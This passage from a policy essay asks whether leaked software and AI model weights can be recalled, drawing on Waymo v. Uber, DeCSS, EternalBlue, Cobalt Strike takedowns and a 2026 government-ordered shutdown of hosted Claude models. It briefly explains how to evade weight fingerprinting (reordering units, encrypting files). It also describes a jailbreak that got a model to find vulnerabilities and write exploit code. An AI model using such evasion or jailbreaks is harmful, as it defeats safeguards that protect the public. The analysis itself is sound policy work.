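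A host could instead fingerprint the file in pieces. A 130-gigabyte model divides into 130,000 pieces of 1 megabyte, and changing one number would leave 129,999 of them intact, so the host would still catch copies with trivial edits. But quantizing the model, or fine-tuning all of its numbers, would change nearly every piece.

Comparing the numbers themselves is more robust. If *w* is the list of original weights and *v* is the list in the suspect file, a standard measure is their cosine similarity:

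similarity = (*w* · *v*) / (‖*w*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of each pair of corresponding numbers, and the bottom adjusts for the overall size of each list. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated lists score close to 0 if the numbers in each average about zero. Suppose fine-tuning adds changes that are unrelated to the original numbers and 1% of their overall size (an invented figure). The similarity is then 1/√(1 + 0.01²), or about 0.99995, so the altered copy is still easy to recognise.

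For this comparison, the developer could give the host only a million numbers from known positions, roughly 0.0015% of a 65-billion-parameter model. That would be enough because two unrelated lists of that length typically score within about 0.001 of zero. The host would have to convert quantized files back into ordinary numbers first, but this is not difficult for common formats.

So a host that looks for ordinary altered copies of weights may be able to find them. These copies also have a weaker legal defence than Claw-Code. If copyright protects weights at all, which is doubtful, a lightly fine-tuned copy keeps nearly everything it protects.

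Looser matching would again flag lawful relatives of the leaked model. Mistral's chief executive said the company had trained Miqu, its leaked model, starting from Meta's Llama 2, so a similarity search for Miqu might flag many lawful models built from Llama 2, much as GitHub's rule led it to disable forks of Anthropic's public repository. The host could have someone review the doubtful cases or set a stricter threshold, but that would miss more of the heavily altered copies.

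Someone trying to avoid detection has better options than fine-tuning. They can reorder a model's internal units, together with their connections, which moves the model's numbers without changing its outputs. The simple comparison then fails unless the host works out the new order. Encrypting the file before uploading it is even easier, and a host without the password cannot compare the contents. Matching would probably work best against casual users reposting a model on the main public sites.

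## Injunctions when copies can be traced and when they cannot: Waymo v. Uber and the DVD code cases

A host can remove a public copy of a leaked file, but only the person who holds a private copy can give it up. A court can issue an injunction ordering that person to do so if the file's owner knows who they are. Courts in California issued injunctions in two disputes that differ on this point. In *Waymo v. Uber*, a self-driving car company had traced about 14,000 stolen files to one engineer. In the DVD code cases, a licensing body for the film and electronics industries wanted to suppress a program that strangers had already posted on websites around the world.

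### One engineer and 14,000 files

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer at Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described Levandowski's actions in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017). In December 2015, Levandowski used his work laptop to download more than 14,000 files, totaling 9.7 gigabytes, from a password-protected store of Waymo's designs. He then connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and wiped the laptop a few days later. He resigned without notice in January 2016. That August, Uber bought his new company, Otto, for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving work.

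Waymo learned of the download only around October 2016, after becoming suspicious about how many staff were leaving to join Levandowski. It waited to sue until it had some evidence that Uber was using the files. The evidence came in December, when a parts supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee drawings of an Uber circuit board. Waymo thought the board closely resembled one in its own lidar, a sensor that maps a car's surroundings with laser beams. It sued in February 2017, and Alsup issued the injunction on 11 May.

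The files had been out of Waymo's control for 17 months by then. But Alsup thought that Levandowski probably still had them, and that at least some of the information had reached Uber. He ordered Uber to:

- use all its authority over Levandowski and its other staff and agents to stop them using the files, and to make them return every copy by 31 May;
- take Levandowski off lidar work, and do what it could to stop him discussing lidar with anyone at the company;
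- provide a sworn account, by 23 June, of everyone who had seen any part of the files and of each person who had held a copy;
- provide a log, by the same date, of every communication in which Levandowski had mentioned lidar to Uber's staff, suppliers or consultants;
- let Waymo's lawyers and one expert inspect its lidar work.

A special master, an outsider who supervises a case for the judge, would check that Uber obeyed the order and could visit its offices. Waymo had to put up $5 million as security before it took effect.

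Any attempt at recall would have to start with something like the sworn account, because an owner can't collect copies without a list of who has them. Uber could reasonably try to compile such a list, because most of the likely holders worked for it or for firms it had hired.

Alsup didn't stop Uber from using the disputed designs. Waymo had claimed 121 trade secrets, and he dismissed one of them as "Optics 101". He thought a ban would hurt Uber's lidar programme out of proportion to the evidence. The owner of stolen weights would find it easier to prove copying. A matching file would be strong evidence because nobody arrives at the same billions of numbers independently, whereas two lidar engineers might well choose the same layout for a circuit board.

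### How far Uber complied

Alsup reviewed Uber's conduct in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018). He found that Uber had substantially complied "for the most part" and rejected many of Waymo's complaints, but the copies were still hard to collect.

Levandowski wasn't a defendant, so Alsup relied on Uber to put pressure on him. Uber had already demanded two personal laptops that he used for work, and he had refused through his lawyer. He also invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. Linder (2017) reported that Uber fired him at the end of May after he missed its deadlines for returning the files. Dismissal was probably the strongest threat Uber had, and carrying it out left the company with less power over him.

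Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, might also have had copies. Uber had hired it to examine Levandowski's files before buying Otto, and he had given it about 100 hard drives. In June 2017, Uber asked the firm to give any Google material to Waymo. But Stroz held the drives under a separate agreement with Levandowski, and Alsup accepted that Uber could not override that agreement. In July, Uber learned that one of its law firms, Morrison & Foerster, had kept some of the material from earlier work for Levandowski.

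In March 2016 Levandowski told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, and several others that he had five discs containing Google information. Shortly afterwards he told them he had destroyed the discs. Uber didn't disclose any of this to Waymo until June 2017, and Alsup ruled that the delay violated an order he had made that March. He referred to the discs' "supposed destruction", presumably because only Levandowski could vouch for it. He also decided to tell the jury that Uber had filed an incomplete log of communications and kept adding to it until September.

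It is unclear whether Waymo recovered every copy. But there is no public sign that the files spread to strangers, and under the injunction, the man who took them could not do the work in which they would have been most useful.

### The settlement and the pardon

Waymo and Uber settled on 9 February 2018, the fifth day of the trial. Uber gave Waymo a 0.34% stake in Uber, worth about $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's trade secrets, according to Axios' *Stunner* (2018). Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said he didn't believe any secrets had passed to Uber.

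The settlement also provided for checking, and the two companies jointly hired an independent software expert. In 2019 the expert reached adverse findings about some functions in Uber's self-driving software. Silicon UK quotes Uber's statement to investors that the findings were final and would probably mean paying for a licence or changing the design. Dave (2019), in *Uber faces costly choices after expert finds it uses Waymo self-driving tech*, reported the same findings for Reuters. So nearly two years after the trial, Uber was still using some of Waymo's technology, even though it had good reason to be careful and knew an expert would inspect its code. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had kept a file, because Uber's engineers may have rebuilt some of the technology from memory.

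Nobody can memorise 65 billion weights, so a company that gives up its last copy of a stolen model can no longer run it. In this respect, an injunction could achieve more with weights than it did with Waymo's designs, although the company could first make an imitation of the model by distillation and hide that.

Levandowski was also prosecuted, and pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts, which concerned a single document tracking the project's progress. In August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, from the US Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The pandemic delayed his prison term, and a full pardon from President Trump in January 2021 spared him from serving it. Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony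 Levandowski* reports that a court had separately ordered him to pay Google $179 million in a contract dispute.

### A program on 118 websites

Film companies scramble the contents of DVDs with an encryption system called CSS, and a DVD player needs secret keys to unscramble them. The DVD Copy Control Association licensed the keys to manufacturers, who had to keep them confidential. According to the Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), Jon Johansen, who lived in Norway, extracted the keys from a licensed company's software and wrote DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs so that people could copy them. He posted it on the web in October 1999. Other people reposted it, including Andrew Bunner, who said he wanted people to be able to watch DVDs on Linux computers.

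The industry first sent demands to the websites and their internet providers, but many sites refused. Quimbee's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Bunner* reports that the program, or a link to it, was on at least 118 websites in 11 US states and 11 countries. In December the association sued every operator it could identify. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2001), a civil liberties group, wrote in its brief for Bunner that the trial court granted an injunction a few weeks later.

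The injunction prohibited the named defendants from posting or distributing DeCSS, the keys or anything derived from them. It didn't cover people who had already downloaded the program and couldn't be named by the association. The trial judge refused to ban links to other sites, calling that "overbroad and extremely burdensome". The judge also admitted that courts elsewhere might not enforce the order, but didn't consider that a reason to refuse it. Jurisdiction was a problem even within the United States. According to CDRinfo's *Justices decree DVD show must go on*, the California Supreme Court ruled in a related case that the association couldn't sue a Texas man in California for posting DeCSS.

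Bunner had apparently taken the program off his own site soon after the association sued, so by January there may have been nothing on it for the injunction to remove. He was the only defendant to appeal. The California Supreme Court decided in 2003 that an injunction of this kind was compatible with free speech if the trial judge's findings were correct, including the finding that CSS was still a secret. It sent the case back to the Court of Appeal to check those findings.

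In February 2004 the Court of Appeal reversed the injunction. It found no evidence of when Bunner first posted DeCSS or that CSS was still secret then, according to Pinsent Masons' *Ban on posting of DVD cracking code overturned*. By the time the association sued, the court said, "untold numbers" of people had downloaded the program (quoted in Fineman 2004, *Cases of Note*). The court concluded that the injunction restricted more speech than necessary to protect the association's property. Stopping Bunner couldn't have restored the secret, so there was very little reason to restrict his speech.

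DeCSS remained available throughout the litigation. Bunner's lawyers argued that it had appeared in print and in university classes as well as online, and supporters put the code on T-shirts. Other programmers wrote separate software to decrypt DVDs, which the free video player VLC has long been able to use.

Film studios had more legal success in New York, where they relied on the DMCA's ban on tools for breaking copy protection, which applies whether or not the tool is secret. A federal court prohibited the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. But the order didn't recall the program either, because anyone who wanted it could still get it elsewhere.

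Court orders did work against businesses. A company called 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software until a federal judge stopped it in 2004, and it closed later that year. People who wanted packaged software with customer support could no longer buy it from 321 Studios, but they could still download a free program. Takedown notices for LLaMA separated casual users from determined ones in much the same way.

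### The interval between theft and circulation

Waymo did better than the DVD association even though it acted far more slowly. Its injunction came 517 days after the download, while the association's came about three months after Johansen posted DeCSS. The useful measure is the interval between theft and circulation, which runs from the first unauthorised copy (or, for an accidental leak, from the accident) until people who cannot all be identified hold copies. The table gives this interval for the two injunction cases and two of the leaks described earlier.

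| Case | First unauthorised copy | Start of circulation | First injunction or takedown notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's files | 11 December 2015 | None known | 11 May 2017 |
| DeCSS | October 1999 | The same month | Demands to websites in late 1999; injunction in January 2000 |
| LLaMA | Between 24 February and 3 March 2023 | 3 March 2023 | Within about a week of the 4chan post |
| Claude Code | 31 March 2026 | Within hours | The same evening |

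An attempt at recall has to fit inside the interval:

time to discover the theft + time to identify the holders + time to get an order + time to carry it out < interval

Waymo took about ten months to discover the download and roughly another four to sue. Alsup issued the injunction 77 days after that and set a deadline 20 days later for returning the files. Such delays would have made containment hopeless with LLaMA or Claude Code, but Waymo could still hope to contain its files because Levandowski hadn't published anything.

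The thief's motive probably matters more than anything the owner's lawyers do. Levandowski admitted taking the project document to benefit himself and Uber, and Waymo's designs would have been worth less to either of them if every other car company had them too. Bunner, by contrast, wanted as many people as possible to have DeCSS. Someone who steals a model to sell access to it has a similar reason to Levandowski's to keep it private, at least for a while, but someone who steals it as a protest or a stunt may publish it within the hour. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep the weights to itself too. They could then stay unpublished for years, but an American judge would have no practical way to make the service return them.

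People who mean to keep a secret can also lose control of it. Suppose each holder of a stolen file has an independent 5% chance per year (an invented figure) of losing control of it through carelessness, a dispute or a second theft. The chance that at least one holder does so within a year is about 19% with four holders and about 64% with 20. So an order that reduces the number of holders is useful even if it misses some of them, provided the file isn't yet in circulation. Once strangers have the file, removing a few copies makes much less difference.

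The owner usually can't tell whether every copy can still be traced. In October 2016, Waymo couldn't have known whether Levandowski had passed the files to one company or five, and it could have learned little from the absence of a public torrent. The sworn account was partly a way to find out, but it depended on people telling the truth, and a thief who has made a secret copy has an obvious reason to lie.

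### Seizure without notice

Seizure without notice under the Defend Trade Secrets Act could help with someone like Levandowski. He could invoke the Fifth Amendment and refuse to hand over his laptops, but officers could take them without his cooperation. They may still need his password if the laptops are encrypted.

The conditions are strict. Besides showing that the target has the secret and can't be trusted with a warning, the owner must show that:

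- it faces immediate and irreparable harm;
- it will probably succeed in proving that the target used improper means to take a trade secret, or conspired to do so;
- refusing the seizure would hurt it more than granting it would hurt the target's legitimate interests, and substantially more than it would hurt anyone else;
- it hasn't publicised the request.

It must provide security as well, and the target can sue for damages if the seizure turns out to be wrongful or excessive.

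Judges seldom went that far at first. In an early exception, *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), a federal judge in New York ordered the seizure of a former employee's copies of his firm's contact lists after the employee had failed to respond to an ordinary order. Trying an ordinary order first is a sensible way to avoid needless raids, but it gives a thief warning and extra time.

Extra time hurts the owner of stolen weights because the thief can use it to send out more copies. At 1 gigabit per second, someone could send Levandowski's 9.7 gigabytes to another person in about 78 seconds, compared with 17 minutes for the largest LLaMA model and 2.2 hours for a 1-terabyte model. Even if the owner's security team noticed the theft as it happened and knew which employee was responsible, and officers arrived at his home exactly 24 hours later, he could already have sent out 83 copies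 of the LLaMA model or about ten of the larger one.

So seizure is too slow to stop someone who is trying to publish. It could still work against a thief who wants to keep the weights private, since acting within 24 hours or even several weeks might be soon enough. The seized machine might also contain records of where else the files had gone, which would help the owner find other holders.

Congress passed the Act five months after Levandowski's download, which would have complicated any application by Waymo. Even without that problem, a search in October 2016 might have recovered little. Waymo knew by then who had taken the files, and a judge might have inferred that he still had them. But officers searching his home would have missed anything on the drives he had sent to Stroz Friedberg, and they would have been too late to seize the five discs. A seizure soon after the download would have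 had a much better chance of success, if Waymo had noticed the download in time. For a developer worried about its weights, better monitoring may help more than a faster application to the court.

### Orders to delete a model

In *Everalbum*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave the company 90 days to delete its face-recognition models and made it confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2022, the agency obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data. In 2023, it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms built from customers' images and to tell third parties to delete theirs.

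These companies had built the models themselves, or paid for them, using data that the FTC said they had no right to use in that way. The agency wasn't trying to recover a stolen model, but the same kind of order could apply to a business that fine-tuned leaked weights and sold the result. Such a business would have an address and customers, and it would risk heavy penalties if it lied about deleting the model.

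The whole procedure depends on knowing who holds the model. Someone has to receive the order, sign the statement and face the consequences if it is false. Rite Aid could pass on the instruction to third parties because it knew who they were. A person who shared a model by torrent can't do that, because they don't know who downloaded it or who those people gave it to. (The orders against servers in the next section partly avoid this problem, because a judge can direct a hosting company to disconnect a machine whose user nobody can name.)

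Even a known holder can't prove that no copy remains. Inspectors can search a company's servers and question its staff, but they may never learn about a drive in an employee's home. Waymo faced the same uncertainty after Levandowski said he had destroyed the discs. A company's claim to have obeyed a deletion order is therefore most convincing when many people inside it would know about a hidden copy, since any of them might report it.

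### Criminal penalties

Prosecution can't bring files back, but the threat of it may deter people from taking them. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft for stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria found that the evidence didn't establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and only the trade-secret convictions stand. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that in September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

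Cases like this probably make employees hesitate to steal files. Ding and Levandowski both had well-paid careers to lose, and both took files from an employer that could check what they had downloaded. Since an outsider who wants a model may need an employee's help, deterring employees could prevent some thefts that would benefit people the law can't reach.

An anonymous leaker has less to fear. A sentence of several years deters little if the chance of being caught is one in a hundred, and someone who expects to stay hidden may think the chance is even lower. Officials of a foreign state can expect their own government to refuse extradition, and they can avoid travelling to countries that would arrest them. If that government ordered the theft, they may well have more to fear from refusing than from an American court.

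## Court action against leaked hacking tools: EternalBlue and Cobalt Strike

Leaked hacking tools resemble a dangerous AI model more closely than Waymo's designs or Claude Code's source code do, because criminals can use the tools against strangers. EternalBlue is an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Security experts widely attribute it to the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and a software update did far more than any court to contain it. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that security professionals use to simulate attacks. Criminals have used unauthorised copies since the mid-2010s, and in 2023 its owner helped win a court order against the servers they ran it on.

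### EternalBlue and the patch that came first

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that used EternalBlue to spread. It infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but most victims could not recover their files even if they paid. Damage estimates are rough. Wired reported in 2018 that WannaCry had cost between $4 billion and $8 billion, and that a White House assessment put NotPetya at more than $10 billion.

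Microsoft had a patch ready because the NSA warned it. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* relays a Washington Post report that the agency told the company about the flaw after learning of EternalBlue's theft. The NSA couldn't get its exploit back, but it could make the stolen copy less useful. On the day of the leak, Ullrich (2017) announced in *ETERNALBLUE* that his security monitoring service would keep its alert level at green because a patch was available.

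A patch has a big advantage over recall. Any copy of an exploit that escapes destruction can still attack every vulnerable machine. But if the owners of 99% of those machines install a patch, every copy stops working against the patched machines, including copies nobody knows about, and nobody has to identify the thief.

Patching also slows an attack that spreads from machine to machine, much as vaccination slows a disease. Suppose each infected computer would infect ten others if none of them had the patch (an invented figure). If a share *p* of computers has it, the number becomes:

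new infections per infected computer = 10 × (1 − *p*)

With 95% of computers patched, each infected computer infects 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. With 80% patched, each infects two others, so one infection leads to more than 1,000 new ones in the tenth round. Real networks are less uniform, because an organisation that skips an update may have thousands of vulnerable machines connected to each other.

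Many machines were still exposed when WannaCry appeared, 59 days after the patch, partly because the patch had looked routine. Ullrich noticed that Microsoft had listed the flaws as not used in any exploit and hadn't credited anyone with reporting them. A critic quoted by Packet Storm complained that no senior official had told the public how serious the problem was. Even professionals had missed the patch. A popular security account on Twitter, cited by Fortune (2017), explained that the leaked tools had worked in researchers' tests because the test systems lacked the March patches.

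Other people couldn't easily update. A hospital, for example, may have to take a scanner out of service or wait for the manufacturer to approve the change. Microsoft no longer supported some old versions of Windows, such as XP, and gave their users a free patch only after WannaCry had started. But about 98% of the infected computers that the security company Kaspersky could see ran Windows 7, which had had a patch since March. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that another leaked tool had infected more than 400,000 computers before WannaCry began.

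It is hard to say how much the patch limited the harm, because a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, also stopped most of WannaCry's spread within hours by registering a web address that turned out to switch the program off. NotPetya had no such switch, and it could use stolen passwords to spread from an unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. Still, hundreds of millions of Windows computers were in use in 2017, and the attacks would probably have been far worse if none had been patched.

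Legal action did very little to contain EternalBlue. Nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers, so there was no one to name in an injunction. The NSA couldn't have sent copyright notices like Meta's or Anthropic's, because US copyright doesn't cover work federal employees produce as part of their jobs. A hosting company couldn't have stopped WannaCry by disconnecting one server, because the program spread directly from computer to computer. US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in 2018 and six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks in 2020. The charges came more than a year after WannaCry and years after NotPetya, and neither North Korea nor Russia was likely to hand anyone over.

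If someone stole a model that is good at finding software flaws, patching could help. The developer would still have the model, so it could use it to look for the flaws the thief is likely to find and warn the companies that can fix them. But the EternalBlue patch had to fix only a few known flaws in one company's product, whereas a capable model could keep finding new ones in any company's. The owners of affected machines would also have to install the fixes faster than they did in 2017. A similar response would work less well against biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes months at best and, unlike a patch, has to be physically delivered.

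### The 2023 order against Cobalt Strike

Fortra, which has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, vets its customers. Fortra's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* says the company once refused to sell a copy to Microsoft, whose investigators wanted to study the tool. Criminals got around the vetting with "cracked" copies, older versions altered to run without a proper licence. The UK's National Crime Agency says criminals downloaded these copies from illegal marketplaces and the dark web, and needed little skill or money to use them.

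Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to ransomware families behind more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service and took control of more than 80% of its IT system.

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York granted an emergency order to Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an association that shares threat information among health organisations. They had sued 16 defendants whose names they didn't know. SecurityWeek's *Technical, Legal Action Taken to Prevent Abuse of Cobalt Strike, Microsoft Software* lists members of the Conti, BlackCat and LockBit ransomware groups among the defendants. The claims included copyright infringement, breach of Microsoft's and Fortra's terms of service, and racketeering.

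The defendants were unlikely to obey an American judge, but the order was useful because criminals who run Cobalt Strike depend on other companies. Their copy has to stay in contact with the computers they have broken into, through a server with an internet address and often a domain name. A hosting company can disconnect the server, and a registry, which manages domain names such as those ending in .com, can reassign the domain.

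The companies first had to find the servers. Rodel Finones, a Microsoft engineer, built a program that connected to every active, public-facing Cobalt Strike server, first on Microsoft's own cloud service and later across the internet. Fortra helped to separate criminals from paying customers by supplying a list of more than 200 watermarks (identifying marks in the software) from illegitimate copies. It had linked these watermarks to 3,500 servers.

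After getting the order, the companies took over all the malicious .com and .net domains within 24 hours. Infected computers that tried to contact 153 seized US domains reached Microsoft instead of the criminals. Hosting companies also received automated notices about more than 1,900 internet addresses around the world. Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023) reports that criminals had used some of the domains to store and share the altered tool, so the seizures also removed places to download it.

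The registries and hosts weren't defendants, but the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century statute, lets federal judges require outsiders to help carry out their orders. Microsoft relied partly on the Act in earlier cases against criminal networks, although Judge Hand's rule against enjoining the whole world might seem to leave such outsiders beyond a court's reach. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* defends these orders as a normal use of a court's powers, even when the defendants avoid the case, and argues that waiting for a comprehensive system of internet governance would amount to doing nothing.

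The judge in such a case hears only from the companies asking for the order, so if they list the wrong server, an innocent business goes offline and may not know why. Christopher Coy, a Microsoft investigator, said his team checked its targets carefully to avoid legitimate businesses that criminals had hacked. That is reassuring, but the plaintiff did the checking. A broad request can do widespread harm, as when Anthropic mistakenly had thousands of lawful forks taken down.

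Microsoft expected to need more than one round of seizures. In TechTarget's *Microsoft, Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike*, Amy Hogan-Burney, who ran Microsoft's cybercrime unit, predicted that criminals would move to new hosts and said the company would seek a permanent injunction. Her colleague Christopher Glyer thought the continuing authority to take down servers mattered more than the first few hundred seizures.

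### How far the number of servers fell

The early results were good. Microsoft and Fortra had been detecting nearly 1,000 cracked Cobalt Strike servers a day, and within months the number fell by 25% worldwide and 50% in the United States. The larger drop in the United States is roughly what one would expect, since American hosts respond quickly to copyright notices. Criminals were already moving servers to China and Russia.

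Police joined the effort in the last week of June 2024, when the National Crime Agency led an operation against 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet service providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, police and their partners had taken down 593 of the instances, or 86%. They seized some servers and notified the companies hosting others.

In March 2025 Fortra announced a much larger fall, of 80% in two years, in the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" (*Update stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike*). The same update puts the average time between detecting a server and taking it down at less than one week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) attributes the faster removals largely to automation. These figures are Fortra's own, and as the vendor it has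 a commercial interest in showing that it has the problem under control.

Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, provides an independent count. The table's first two rows come from its *Botnet Threat Update* (2023), and the rest come from the *Botnet Threat Update* for late 2025 and the *Botnet Threat Update* (2026). The weekly averages are calculated from Spamhaus' totals.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Average per week |
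|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | 2,657 | 202 |
| January to March 2023 | 2,182 | 170 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 159 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 131 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 43 |

At first sight, these numbers conflict with Fortra's account. The weekly average in early 2025 was only 6% lower than in the quarter just before the order. The numbers also fluctuated in the years between. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2024) recorded a 41% fall in the first half of 2024, but Spamhaus found a 12% rise in the second half, right after the police operation. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) concludes that law enforcement often had only a temporary effect on malicious servers that year.

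But the two organisations may be measuring different things. Spamhaus seems to count the servers it finds over a whole period, whereas Fortra's figure may describe how many are online at one time. These are related by a simple formula:

servers online = servers set up per week × average weeks each one lasts

If criminals set up about 170 new servers a week in early 2023 and 1,000 were online at once, each server lasted about six weeks. If they set up about 159 a week in early 2025 and each lasted one to two weeks, only 160 to 320 were online at once, 68% to 84% fewer. Fortra's figure of an 80% drop is therefore plausible, even though criminals were setting up servers almost as often as before. This is only a rough check, because Spamhaus and Fortra won't have detected exactly the same servers, and Fortra starts timing a server only once it has detected it.

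The fall in 2026 is different, because criminals apparently set up far fewer Cobalt Strike servers in the first place. Spamhaus doesn't know whether the cause was the takedowns, a change in criminals' tactics or both. Newly observed malicious servers of every kind fell by more than 60% at the Chinese hosts Alibaba and Tencent, so action by those companies may also have helped. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a brief jump in December 2025 on the networks of a single new organisation, which may have made the previous total unusually high.

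Some criminals probably switched to Sliver, a free open-source program with a similar purpose, which replaced Cobalt Strike at the top of Spamhaus's list. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Cobalt Strike servers fell by 73%, but Sliver servers rose from 1,177 to 3,008, so the combined total fell by only 22%. Fortra's copyright argument wouldn't work against Sliver, because its developers let anyone copy it, although a judge could still act against servers used for crime. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike still made up about half of the servers it detected running such tools in 2025.

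The orders made cracked copies of Cobalt Strike more trouble to use, but didn't recall them. Fortra and Microsoft analysed about 50,000 different cracked copies during their investigation. Taking down a server doesn't delete the copy its user keeps elsewhere, and that person can install it on a new server the same day, so the takedowns had to continue.

### Leaked weights on rented and private machines

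Suppression worked on Cobalt Strike because investigators could find a copy in use, recognise it as unauthorised and tell someone other than the criminal to disconnect it. The table compares these conditions with those for leaked weights.

| Condition | Cracked Cobalt Strike | Weights on rented cloud machines | Weights on private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can detect use | Yes, through the server's public connections | Only if the user offers the model to others | Usually not |
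| Someone can recognise the copy | Yes, partly from watermarks | Perhaps, if the provider can inspect the files | Only by searching the premises |
| A third party can stop it | Hosts and domain registries | The cloud provider | Nobody, in most cases |

The closest match is a person who offers a stolen model as a paid online service. Customers need an address to connect to, and investigators can find it just as easily. The developer could send the service test questions and compare the answers with its own model's. If the answers matched closely, a judge could order the hosting company to disconnect the service without knowing who ran it.

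Someone who rents a machine for private use is much harder to find. They can connect through an encrypted link, so a program like Finones's would have nothing to detect from outside. The cloud provider can see that a customer is using AI chips heavily, but so are many of its other customers. If the law and its contract allowed it to look, and the customer hadn't encrypted the weights, the provider might recognise them by comparing them with a sample from the developer, as a site like GitHub could. Otherwise it would probably need a tip-off or a payment record.

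Once the provider knows which account to close, though, it can act immediately. It can also check customers before renting to them, as Spamhaus recommends that ordinary hosting companies do. But some hosts don't want to cooperate. In the first half of 2026, Spamhaus found 931 new malicious servers at Stark Industries, a host that it describes as widely believed to be run by and for Russian-affiliated attackers. Recorded Future reports that other hosts survive sanctions by quickly changing their names. A thief may find fewer hosts that can run a very large model, because such a model needs scarcer hardware than Cobalt Strike does.

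A court can do little about a model running on private hardware. The machine need not be connected to the internet, and it uses electricity and gives off heat like any other busy computer. Investigators can get a search warrant or an injunction against an owner they already suspect, but they have no list of addresses to work through.

Takedowns are also more likely to come too late with leaked weights. Ransomware attackers may need a server for weeks while they explore a victim's network, so taking it down after a few days can interrupt the attack. A takedown could also interrupt someone using a stolen model to run a long series of cyberattacks from rented machines. But a person who wanted instructions for making a weapon might need the model for only an afternoon, and they would still have the instructions after the provider closed their account.

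## A hosted model withdrawn by government order: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer worldwide. None of the takedown notices or court orders against leaked files had a comparable effect, and this letter wouldn't have either if copies of the weights had been circulating.

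### From the letter to the shutdown

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters to block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend software against attack.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's demand that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the demand covered a user in Toronto, a Canadian visiting Texas and some of Anthropic's own staff.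 It didn't cover Americans, but they lost access too because, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic says the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a more alarming account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

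Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all eight could produce the same exploit code.

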